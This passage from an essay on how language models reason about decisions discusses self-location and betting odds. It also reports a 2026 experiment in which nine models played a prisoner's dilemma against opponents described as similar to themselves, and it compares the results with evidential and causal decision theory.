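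None of the three domains involves self-location, and the method would have to change to cover it. Smolin and Wilder treat three instructions as equivalent: to act above a certain probability, to weigh two kinds of error in a certain ratio, and to accept a bet at the corresponding odds. They are equivalent when each decision happens once. But suppose an evidential halfer is told on waking to "act if tails is more than 60% likely". It gives tails 50%, so it doesn't act. Yet it would buy Armstrong's coupon at 60p, because it expects to win twice after tails. A single underlying probability can't explain both responses, even though the agent is consistent. Researchers would have to model the number of repeated bets as well as the belief, or use bets that pay only once per experiment.

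Models that seem to agree in conversation can behave very differently in experiments on cooperation. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma after reading how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions at each level. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

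| Model | Response to rising similarity |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then fell back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Chose more or less at random, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

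The six models in the top row act roughly like evidential reasoners. With the payoffs from the Kimi experiment, if the other player makes the same choice with probability s, the expected payoff is 2s − 1 for cooperating and 2 − 2s for defecting, so an evidential agent cooperates when s is above 75%. As the score rose, the models argued steadily more often in their written reasoning that similar agents will choose alike, which supports this reading. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as an agent following CDT would.

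Some of the cooperation is less principled. An evidential agent should care about how strongly its choice is correlated with the other player's, but models responded to prompt changes that gave them no better information about that correlation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Several models cooperated less when the prompt described the same measure as a difference instead of a similarity.

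ChatGPT 5.2 took one box in conversation, and GPT 5.4 mini defected against a player described as 100% similar to it. These are different models, so the results don't show that either is inconsistent. To test for inconsistency, researchers would have to give a single version of one model the puzzle, the bets and the game many times, in several wordings. The seven-model test and the 39-model poll each recorded only the models' stated answers.
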